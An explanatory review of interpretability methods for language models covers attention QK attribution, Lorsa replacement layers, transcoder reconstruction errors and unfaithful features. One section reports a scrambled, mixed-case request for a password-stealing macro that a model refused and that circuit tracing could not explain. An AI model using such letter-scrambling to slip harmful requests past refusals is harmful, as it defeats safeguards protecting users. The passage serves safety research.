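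Fully explaining a score does not fully explain the attention weight. The weight depends on how a position's score compares with the scores at other positions, so a term that is the same at every position has no effect, however large it is. Leaving normalization and word order aside, the second sum and the term $b^\top W_{QK} b$ have the same value for every $k$, so the softmax cancels them. A researcher who reads only the list of terms for the position with the most attention could mistake one of these for the reason it received the most.

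Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method computes the terms for every position, including negative ones that reduce attention to a position, but researchers have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. The method also misses positional information in many models. These models use rotary embeddings, which change the query-key multiplication depending on where the two words are. That information never enters the residual stream, so no feature there can represent it.

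### Assigning an edge to heads

QK attribution works on one head at a time, so a researcher needs to know which heads to examine. With transcoders this is hard to determine, because one edge can span many layers and combine a huge number of paths through the heads.

The solution is to put features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one. Kamath and colleagues call this checkpointing. In a network with 12 heads per layer, each edge then has only 12 heads to consider. If the source feature $s$ is at position $k$ and the target feature $t$ is at position $q$ one layer later, head $h$ contributes

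$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\; \alpha^h_{q,k}\;\, v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s$$

This number is the head loading. Like edges in the older graphs, it contains the recorded attention weight $\alpha^h_{q,k}$ as a constant. But the constant now belongs to a specific head, position and layer, so the researcher can look up the QK attribution behind it. An edge may still combine several heads in the same layer, but not a chain of heads.

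Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to get features at every layer. One replaced the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features combine information from several positions. Another kept the transcoders for the MLP layers and trained autoencoders on the attention outputs. In both, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The third, which trained autoencoders on the residual stream itself, worked better, and they adopted it.

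Using residual-stream autoencoders instead of transcoders makes the MLP layers nonlinear again. Transcoders were attractive mainly because the connection between two features came from a dot product that was the same on every prompt. With residual-stream autoencoders, an effect that passes through an MLP layer is measured by a gradient, which is valid for small changes around one particular input. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be hard to interpret or highly specific to the prompt.

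This trade reduces the risk that the graph shows a transcoder's way of computing something instead of the network's own. The edges no longer describe a substitute for the MLP layers, and the autoencoders only identify which features are active. But the resulting explanation is more local, so it is less useful for understanding how the network treats other prompts.

### "Aunt Sally" and the opposite of small

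The first test used the prompt on which the old graph showed only that "Sally" came from "Sally". On this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku must mark the first "Sally" as the name that followed "Aunt" and find that name again when "Aunt" reappears.

For the first step, the head loadings showed that one group of heads carried nearly all the strong edges from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores came mostly from features for first names on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, which means these heads attend from a name to the title before it.

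For the second step, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their QK circuits seem to combine two heuristics, one that looks for any name and one that looks for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the input to these heads' QK circuits, so the content available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

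This intervention is well aimed because it changes only the part of a feature's effect that frozen attention hides. The researchers think they had to change so many heads because others compensate, with a later head starting to attend to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing less than half as many. So a head's loading measures what it contributed on this run, which may be quite different from what the network would lose without it.

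The usual description of an induction head, that it looks for whatever followed the current word last time, is incomplete. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features interacted with key-side features for the token after "Mary", as the usual description predicts. But "name of aunt/uncle" features on the query and key sides also interacted with each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contributed little. The head therefore makes at least two independent comparisons, and Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

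A long list of feature pairs may not be the most convenient way to describe a head that makes several comparisons. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the joint space of queries and keys into a few low-rank components that a person can interpret. A score is high when the query and the key align within one of these components. After testing the method in a simplified setting, they applied it to large language models and found components for semantic categories and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together.

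The results for the antonym prompt were similar to those for "Aunt Sally". When Haiku gave the opposite of "petit", only a limited group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Turning down the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to output "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Turning down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. So the heads depend on information that the question asks for an opposite, and the old graph did not show this dependence.

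### How the model picks option B

For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the letter "B" gets copied to "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A head at the end of the prompt would then attend to that feature and copy the letter to the end of the prompt, leading later heads to attend to the "B" token.

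The QK attributions supported the central part of this. A fairly small group of heads carried the edges to the answer, and they attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features. Part of the score came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

The researchers then turned down the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens, and in further experiments also added them to option A or option C. Again they changed only the heads' key-side inputs. The model's answer changed as they varied the features, and they consider the mechanism validated. This result rules out the possibility that the model simply picks the second option. It is weaker evidence for the letter's exact route, since the experiments changed the "correct answer" features but not the letter.

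The explanation also leaves open the most interesting question, how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the end of World War II in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace the mechanism further. They explained how the model finds an answer it has marked as correct, but most of the process that marks it remained hidden in the error nodes.

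### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question, as they had expected it to do.

They traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active only on its own prompt. Yet both got strong inputs from similar features on the "banana" token, some for nouns in general and some for bananas. These input features varied a little between the prompts, but nothing about them explained why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

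Different attention heads carried the edge on each prompt. The researchers call those on the yellow prompt concordance heads and those on the red prompt discordance heads. Pairing "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns the information there into "plausible property", while a discordance head's OV circuit turns similar information into "discordant statement".

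A graph that adds all heads together can't represent this. It would show similar banana features leading to opposite conclusions but omit the step that decides between them.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed the query-side input to these heads, turning one "red" feature up and one "yellow" feature down. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No", even when the changes were moderate. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to flip an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to fit, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

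The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. Features on "23" for numbers spaced five apart interacted with features for the 5 or the 6, and the signs of these interactions matched those in the banana case. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum.

Some of the evidence comes from the original network's weights, so misleading autoencoder features could not have produced it. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that two positions raise the score when they share a direction, and a negative one means that sharing it lowers the score. This is what one would expect from heads that detect matches and heads that detect mismatches.

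It is less certain that "concordance head" is a good name in general, because the evidence comes from only two kinds of question. When Anthropic's researchers presented HeadVis, a tool for visualizing attention heads, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they pointed out that a head can behave quite differently on ordinary text than on a narrow task. Kamath and colleagues give a similar caution about their own labels, which describe a head's role on the prompt under study.

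### Replacing the attention layers too

QK attribution leaves the original heads in place and explains them one by one. This works best if each head does only one thing, at least on the prompt being studied. Some researchers suspect that a network has more attention behaviors than heads, so one behavior may be spread over several heads while one head takes part in several behaviors. This would be the same problem that neurons have, and they call it attention superposition.

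If so, the natural remedy is to train a wide, sparse replacement for attention layers, which worked for MLP layers. Anthropic's researchers started with this approach, according to an earlier update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They hoped that an "attention replacement layer" would answer most of their questions about attention at once, and then moved on to several narrower studies.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced a replacement called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It takes the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, so its activity at position $i$ is a single number:

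$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, \left(w_v^\top x_j\right)$$

Here $w_v$ is the direction the head reads and $A_{i,j}$ is an attention pattern that Lorsa computes for itself. The terms of the sum show how much each earlier token contributed. At every token, only the heads with the largest activity write to the output. He and colleagues trained Lorsas for every layer of two open models, with these sizes:

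| Per layer | Pythia-160M, original | Pythia-160M, Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Dimensions copied by each head | 64 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Heads active per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia repeats the word "you" when "you" followed the current word earlier in the text. Two of Pythia's original heads share this job almost equally, so studying either one alone would miss about half of it. He et al. estimate that about 25% of the Lorsa heads they found are spread over several original heads.

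Lorsa can split one task among several specialized heads. When Llama processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the equals sign. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In an automated comparison on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 layer-wise tests and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the rest.

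Lorsa simplifies what heads copy much more than where they attend. He et al. wanted each head to have a simple QK circuit too, but performance dropped when they reduced its dimensions. They kept the original size and saved parameters by having groups of heads share a QK circuit, so the 6,000 Lorsa heads for Pythia use 96 QK circuits. They suggest that one attention behavior may need several query-key dimensions. The "Aunt Mary Sue" result also supports this.

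Lorsa has other limitations that matter especially for circuit tracing. More than half of its heads were inactive. It handles each layer separately, so it can't capture a behavior that is spread over several layers. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together through their QK circuits failed, and the "Sally" prompt depends on heads working together in just this way.

The same group at Fudan University, OpenMOSS, has since combined the two kinds of replacement. Its complete replacement models, introduced in February 2026, use transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsas for the attention layers, according to the project page of its software library, *Llamascopium*. Anyone can generate graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. Attention units have their own nodes in these graphs, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with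 Interpretable Attention*. Selecting one shows the features that contribute most to where it attends, both as query-key pairs and as totals for single features.

This recovers much of the missing information, but it changes what is being explained. QK attribution explains scores that the original heads computed, whereas in a complete replacement model Lorsa computes the scores. Lorsa is trained to produce the right output and is not required to attend to the same places. He and colleagues report that its QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. OpenMOSS's documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends starting training from the original attention weights, which should keep the two closer together but does not guarantee that they match. A Lorsa head could still reach the right output by attending for a different reason, much as a transcoder could reach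 it through a different computation.

Replacing attention doesn't remove the reason for freezing it, because the formula for $z_i$ still multiplies attention weights by content, and both depend on the features. Edges into a Lorsa node therefore add up simply only if the weights $A_{i,j}$ are treated as constants, and explaining those weights takes a separate breakdown. Replacing a second kind of layer also adds a second source of error.

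One way to avoid freezing attention is to measure the edges between features by experiment. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and Lorsas to identify features in Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network. To measure one feature's effect on another, they subtracted the first from the residual stream and let the rest of the network run normally, so the resulting edges include effects on where later layers attend. These edges don't add up as linear ones do, and each source feature needs its own run. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently the units responded to one kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the original MLP neurons 2.05.

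### Retraining the network to attend less

Sparse-attention post-training instead changes the network to make its attention easier to explain. Draye and colleagues used it to make their sparse version of GPT-2. They measured how many fewer heads and query-key pairs this version used on tasks that included working out which of two people a sentence refers to and completing a range of years with a later year.

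Having fewer heads is a practical gain because a researcher can examine a handful individually but would struggle with dozens. Fewer connections also leave fewer attention scores to explain. However, the graphs still rely on cross-layer transcoders, so retraining does not fix the errors in the MLP replacement. For both versions of GPT-2, the transcoders had a replacement score above 80%, so most of the influence on the output ran through features and the rest through error nodes.

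Similar prediction loss is weak evidence that an explanation of the retrained network also explains the original, because two networks can predict text equally well in different ways. To get from "large" to "small", one of these two networks relies mainly on five heads, while the other spreads the computation across more than forty.

Most of the forty heads may do the same thing, and retraining may have only removed the duplicates. The five-head explanation would then give the right function but understate how widely the original network spreads it. But some of the forty may do something else that retraining replaced or moved elsewhere, and the sparse graph would not show this. Disabling the same five heads in both networks would be a direct check. Even if they did the same job in both, the original would probably be less affected, because other heads readily compensated when Kamath and colleagues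 changed a few in Haiku.

The problem disappears if people use the sparse network itself, since the explanation is then about the model they rely on. This looks practical for GPT-2, because the increase in prediction loss is tiny. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and a developer would need to know that a much larger model could lose most of its attention connections with a similarly small increase in loss.

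## Reconstruction errors and what they hide

Even a full account of where the model attends would leave parts of the MLP layers unexplained. The local replacement model fills these gaps with error terms, which make it match the original model exactly on the one prompt it was built for, however bad the transcoder. But the error terms are only correct as long as every feature keeps the value it had on that prompt.

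### A correction for one input

Suppose, for simplicity, that an MLP layer outputs a single number. On the prompt under study, the layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7. The error term is 3, so the local replacement model gives 7 + 3 = 10. A researcher then suppresses a feature in an earlier layer. The original layer's output drops to 4 and the transcoder's to 6. The error term is a recorded constant, so it stays at 3, and the local replacement model gives 6 + 3 = 9.

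| | Before the change | After the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP layer | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Transcoder alone | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Error term | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Local replacement model | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The local model was exact before the change and is now off by 5. The transcoder alone would have been off by 2, so the correction has increased the error. In general, if the transcoder's true error is $e$ before the change and $e'$ after it, the local model is off by $e - e'$, which here is 3 − (−2) = 5. The local model therefore stays exact even when the transcoder's error is large, as long as that error stays the same.

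In the original network, the gap between the MLP layer's output and its transcoder's output depends on the suppressed feature. The graph can't represent this dependence, because error nodes have no incoming edges. A researcher would therefore see an effect of 1 where the true effect is 6, and the graph wouldn't show where the other 5 comes from.

A low average error doesn't rule this out. In the example, the transcoder was closer to the original after the change than before it, yet it still got the effect wrong by a factor of six. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feature recovery, points out that the fixed dot product between two features is a property of the transcoder, and of the original network only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP layer. The survey adds that no bound on the approximation error carries over into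 the attributions. A graph that shows an edge weight of 3 therefore gives no margin of error for it.

Such a bound would require more than the usual error figures. If an MLP layer computes $x$ and its replacement computes $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the two never differ by more than 0.01, but the replacement's slope ranges from −9 to 11 while the layer's slope is always 1. Real transcoders are piecewise linear and unlikely to be this extreme. But attributions depend on how outputs respond to inputs, and transcoders are trained only to match the outputs.

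### How large the errors are

The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalized reconstruction error, averaged over layers, of about 11.5% for 18L, with 88 active features per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features in total, so its higher error probably reflects the larger model rather than a worse dictionary.

Without error terms, and with attention recomputed rather than frozen, errors of this size changed 18L's most likely next token on half the test prompts. The test included only tokens on which the original model's confidence was below 80%, where a small error can change the top prediction, so agreement on easier tokens would presumably be higher. Applying the 50% figure to Haiku would be risky because its CLT has nearly twice the error.

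An outside replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, gave a similar result. Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 Small, which has about 590,000 features, reached 59% token accuracy with 79 active features per token, which Goodfire considers consistent with the 2025 results. Its accuracy is nine points higher, but GPT-2 Small is a much simpler model, so the difference doesn't mean that Goodfire's CLT is better.

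Averaging the error over layers also hides large differences between them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and measured the fraction of variance unexplained in each layer. This is the squared error divided by the variance of the true output, so always predicting the layer's average output would score 100%. When every layer could use ten features per token, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

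The errors are therefore largest in the middle of the network. This is unfortunate because the more abstract features are common there, at least in the models Ameisen and colleagues studied. Features near the input and output mostly stand for particular words.

To address this, Zhuo and colleagues set a single limit of 360 features per token for the whole model, so that training the CLT allocated them to the layers where they helped most. This moved features from the last layers to the middle ones, and the overall unexplained variance fell from 27.64% to 27.07%. In layers 15 to 19 it fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points, which still leaves a large error. Because the measure squares the error, 27% unexplained variance means the error vector is typically about half as long as the output's deviation from its average.

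Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. In the same study, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. Halving the unexplained variance by adding features would take roughly 76 times as many, if the trend held that far, but Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range.

### How much of a graph comes from error nodes

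Reconstruction error is a property of the transcoder, measured over a lot of text. A researcher studying a particular graph also wants to know how much of that graph depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this, the replacement score and the completeness score.

Both start from the graph's edge weights $A_{s \to t}$. A program drops the minus signs and divides each edge by the total of all the edges into the same node. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

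$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

The entry $B_{t,s}$ is the total influence of node $s$ on node $t$. With $o$ for the output node, the scores are

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{\text{tokens } e} B_{o,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}$$

Here $v$ runs over the features and the output, and $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The output has a weight of one.

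The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at a token rather than at an error node, the only other possible endpoint. Each step follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share of the input. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the immediate input to each important node comes from something other than errors.

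For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78.

Long paths lower the replacement score because each step may lead to an error node. If every node got 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness would be 0.90 regardless of path length, but the replacement score would be 0.81 for paths of two edges and 0.59 for paths of five.

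Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for one example, the graph for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners that 18L completes with "telephone". Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. The paper gives averages over its 260 test prompts only in a chart. Shi and colleagues' survey cites the 0.61 as if it described the CLT in general and concludes that 39% of the influence runs through errors, but that figure applies only to the patent examiner graph.

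Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts. They selected the prompts in a similar way, leaving out those whose next token was very common, had already appeared in the prompt, or was one the model predicted too confidently. They compared four rules for deciding which features are active. JumpReLU is the rule from the 2025 paper, and the TopK rules keep a set number of the strongest features.

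| Rule for activating features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Average replacement score | Average completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

So even with the best of these CLTs, about 38% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes on an average prompt. The replacement scores are close to the 0.61 of the 2025 example, but the model, dictionary and prompts all differ, so the similarity doesn't show that 0.61 was typical of 18L.

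JumpReLU reconstructed the MLP outputs worst of the four but had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes that avoid error nodes. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more complete graph.

The scores also ignore cancellation between edges, because the program uses the absolute value of each edge. Suppose a feature has incoming edges of +5 and −4 from other features and +1 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 2, and without the error node it would be 1. The error node supplies half of the final value but gets only a tenth of the influence. A replacement score measures the weight of paths, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the features account for 60% of the logit.

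### A refusal that could not be traced

An average is also a poor guide to any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an Office macro that would search for passwords and steal them. They scrambled the letters in the words describing the harmful part and mixed capitals with lowercase. Haiku refused, and the graph contains features related to refusal at the start of its reply. A researcher would want to trace these features back to whatever in the request activated them.

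Tracing the refusal back through the scrambled words turned out to be impossible, because almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, where every path ended. Haiku must have got something from the words, since it refused, but the dictionary had no features for it. The graph doesn't show whether the model unscrambled the request and recognized it as harmful or just reacted to the odd spelling. These two explanations predict different behavior on a harmless request with scrambled letters.

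Ameisen and colleagues don't find the failure surprising, because the prompt is very unlike the text they trained the CLT on. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose, so the method is probably weakest on some of the prompts that safety researchers would most want explained.

Anyone who opens this graph can see that error nodes dominate it, so the failure is at least obvious. But a graph in which a third of the influence comes from errors can still look complete, especially after pruning.

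### Reconstructing each layer and replacing the whole model

The scores so far all measure how well features account for the original network's activations when every layer receives the correct input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call this reconstruction and distinguish it from replacement, which is how well the features can perform the MLP layers' computation unaided. They measure reconstruction by the unexplained variance in each layer. To measure replacement, they swap out the MLP layers, run the whole network without error terms and compare its predictions with the original's, using KL divergence and the share of prompts with the same top token.

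The graph's replacement score is classed as a measure of reconstruction, which is confusing given its name but reasonable. The score comes from the local replacement model, where the error terms keep every layer's input correct, so it doesn't measure what would happen if errors built up.

A transcoder that reconstructs an MLP's output perfectly can replace the MLP without changing the network's predictions, but when reconstruction is imperfect, the size of the error is not a reliable guide to whether the predictions are preserved. Suppose an MLP output has a component of size 10 that has no effect on later layers and a component of size 1 that determines the next token. A transcoder that reproduces only the large component has a squared error of about 1%, but the network's prediction is wrong. If it reproduces only the small component instead, the error is about 99% and the prediction is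 right.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a milder version of this in real models. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, this did badly at both tasks, with an unexplained variance above 100%. They then trained a linear map for each layer to adjust the pruned output. This brought the network's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the unexplained variance was still substantially higher. Adding more trained terms reduced the unexplained variance but did not bring the predictions any closer.

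They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior. They trained the linear maps partly to match the original model's predictions, while standard transcoders learn only to match MLP outputs, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training. The measures still diverge, and if anything the result suggests that a modest amount of training on predictions can improve replacement a lot while leaving reconstruction poor.

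The order partly reversed on graph scores. Gemma Scope transcoders, a public set from Google DeepMind, had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity. A researcher choosing between two dictionaries could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which score they used.

Other work also suggests that variance is a poor guide to importance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's internal vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, a combination of a few directions closely tied to output words, held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part did so in only 5%.

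Nobody has shown that a transcoder's errors contain parts like this, but an error of 11.5% is large enough to contain one. A researcher therefore can't tell from the figure alone whether the features include what matters.

One response is to train dictionaries on the network's predictions. According to the survey, Braun and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders in 2024, and it made them more efficient. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token, while a version trained on predictions and later activations used two. However, autoencoders trained on predictions alone learned different features each time, and the network computed its output through different intermediate steps. Training on predictions alone therefore improves the replacement's output but makes it a worse guide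 to how the network computes that output, which a circuit is supposed to explain.

### What the errors contain

The evidence suggests that reconstruction errors are not random noise, so they may hide something of interest. Nearly all of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders.

Engels and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, tested whether linear regression could predict an autoencoder's error from the activation being reconstructed. They used public autoencoders, mainly for two Gemma 2 models. Linear regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. These values would be near zero if the error were pure noise.

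Tokens with large errors under a small autoencoder also tended to have large errors under a bigger one. A larger dictionary thus reduces the overall error, but contexts that were hard to reconstruct mostly stay that way. If transcoders behave similarly, researchers can't count on scale alone to fix the errors on prompts like the scrambled request.

Errors can be predictable without consisting of missing features that a person could name. Engels and colleagues suggest that errors have several sources: features the autoencoder never learned, dense activity that no sparse dictionary can capture well, and distortions that the autoencoder itself introduces. Only the first would give a researcher new nodes to label. When they trained new autoencoders on the errors, the linearly predictable part was somewhat easier to reconstruct than the rest, with 54% of its variance unexplained against 59%. Both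 parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

It is not clear how much of the error better dictionaries could remove. By extrapolating a curve fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large autoencoder would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results, and suggested that activations contain an unstructured part. In support of this, they found that extra features barely helped autoencoders trained on random Gaussian data. But these error floors are extrapolations for a particular kind of dictionary, and another kind might have a lower floor. Zhuo and colleagues' curve for CLTs has no floor, though a floor would be hard to detect over the fourfold range of sizes they tested.

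The most direct way to test whether errors matter to a circuit is to remove them. Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They placed autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and kept the errors as separate nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, so the circuits relied on a part of the activations that nobody could interpret. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

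The milder result is more comparable to circuit tracing, whose error nodes also represent missing MLP output. An MLP error contains only part of what one layer adds, while an error in the residual stream can contain anything the network has computed so far. But circuit tracing has an MLP error at every layer and position. The top-token test on 18L is in effect the same experiment with all of these errors removed at once, and the prediction changed on half the prompts.

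## Sparse features that reach the same output by different steps

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could compute its outputs differently from the MLP layer it replaces. Similarly, one program can sort a list by swapping neighboring items and another by merging sorted halves, and the sorted list doesn't show which program produced it.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, so if its features are readable and reconstruct the activations, the description is valid however the network produced them. A transcoder instead describes a computation, so it can have readable features and low error on its training data while performing a different computation from the network's. The difference may only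 appear on unusual inputs.

Working layer by layer limits how far the replacement model's steps can diverge from the network's. The features have to match the network's true values after every MLP layer, with only one nonlinear step between matches. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. But one MLP layer is a large step, and Olah found that a transcoder can compute a layer's output in the wrong way even when the layer is trivially simple.

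### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder with the tanh sparsity penalty easily learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then added one special input, $p$, whose first three numbers are 1 and whose other numbers are 0. When $p$ made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that contributes

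$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$, which is correct because the absolute value of 1 is 1. The transcoder has memorized $p$, while the original network has no such feature and handles each number separately, treating $p$ like any other input.

Training for sparsity favors a datapoint feature because it can represent $p$ with one active feature, while the ordinary features need three, one for each nonzero number. For example, if $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the datapoint feature's pre-activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs exactly $p$. If only two of the three numbers are nonzero, their sum is at most 2 and the feature stays off. To represent $p$ with only one active feature, the transcoder must also keep the three ordinary features off when $p$ appears. In Olah's experiment, their encoder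 vectors had rotated so that they stayed off.

Datapoint features depended on how often $p$ recurred multiplied by how strongly the training penalized active features. This makes sense because using fewer active features on $p$ lowers the training loss only slightly when $p$ is rare, and not at all when there is no sparsity penalty.

The text used to train transcoders repeats many passages, such as license terms, famous quotations and website boilerplate. Language models very likely memorize some of these too, and a datapoint feature for a passage the model memorized would be correct. So a feature for one particular passage doesn't alone show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training text would help with exact copies, but common phrases recur in any large collection of text.

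### Matching slopes as well as outputs

A small change to the input reveals the datapoint feature. If the first number in $p$ rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the original network rises. In the transcoder, with the values of $\lambda$ and $b$ above, the datapoint feature's activation rises by 0.1, which raises all three outputs.

The Jacobian collects these responses in a matrix. Each entry is the slope of one output with respect to one input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the matrices are

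$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs agree at $p$, but according to the transcoder, each of them depends on all three inputs.

Olah therefore tried adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the squared difference between the two Jacobians. For a real MLP layer these matrices have millions of entries, and computing them for every token would be extremely expensive. A cheaper way is to pick a random direction $v$ and compare how the two outputs respond to a small step along it:

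$$\mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \right\|^2$$

Averaged over random directions, this is proportional to the squared difference between the full matrices. With the new term, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the three ordinary features remained slightly rotated, so the match was still imperfect.

A transcoder can also satisfy such a term unhelpfully, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature is barely active, so it adds almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on total activation, but its large weights still contribute fully to the slope. The tanh penalty discourages this because it is closer to counting active features than to adding up their activations.

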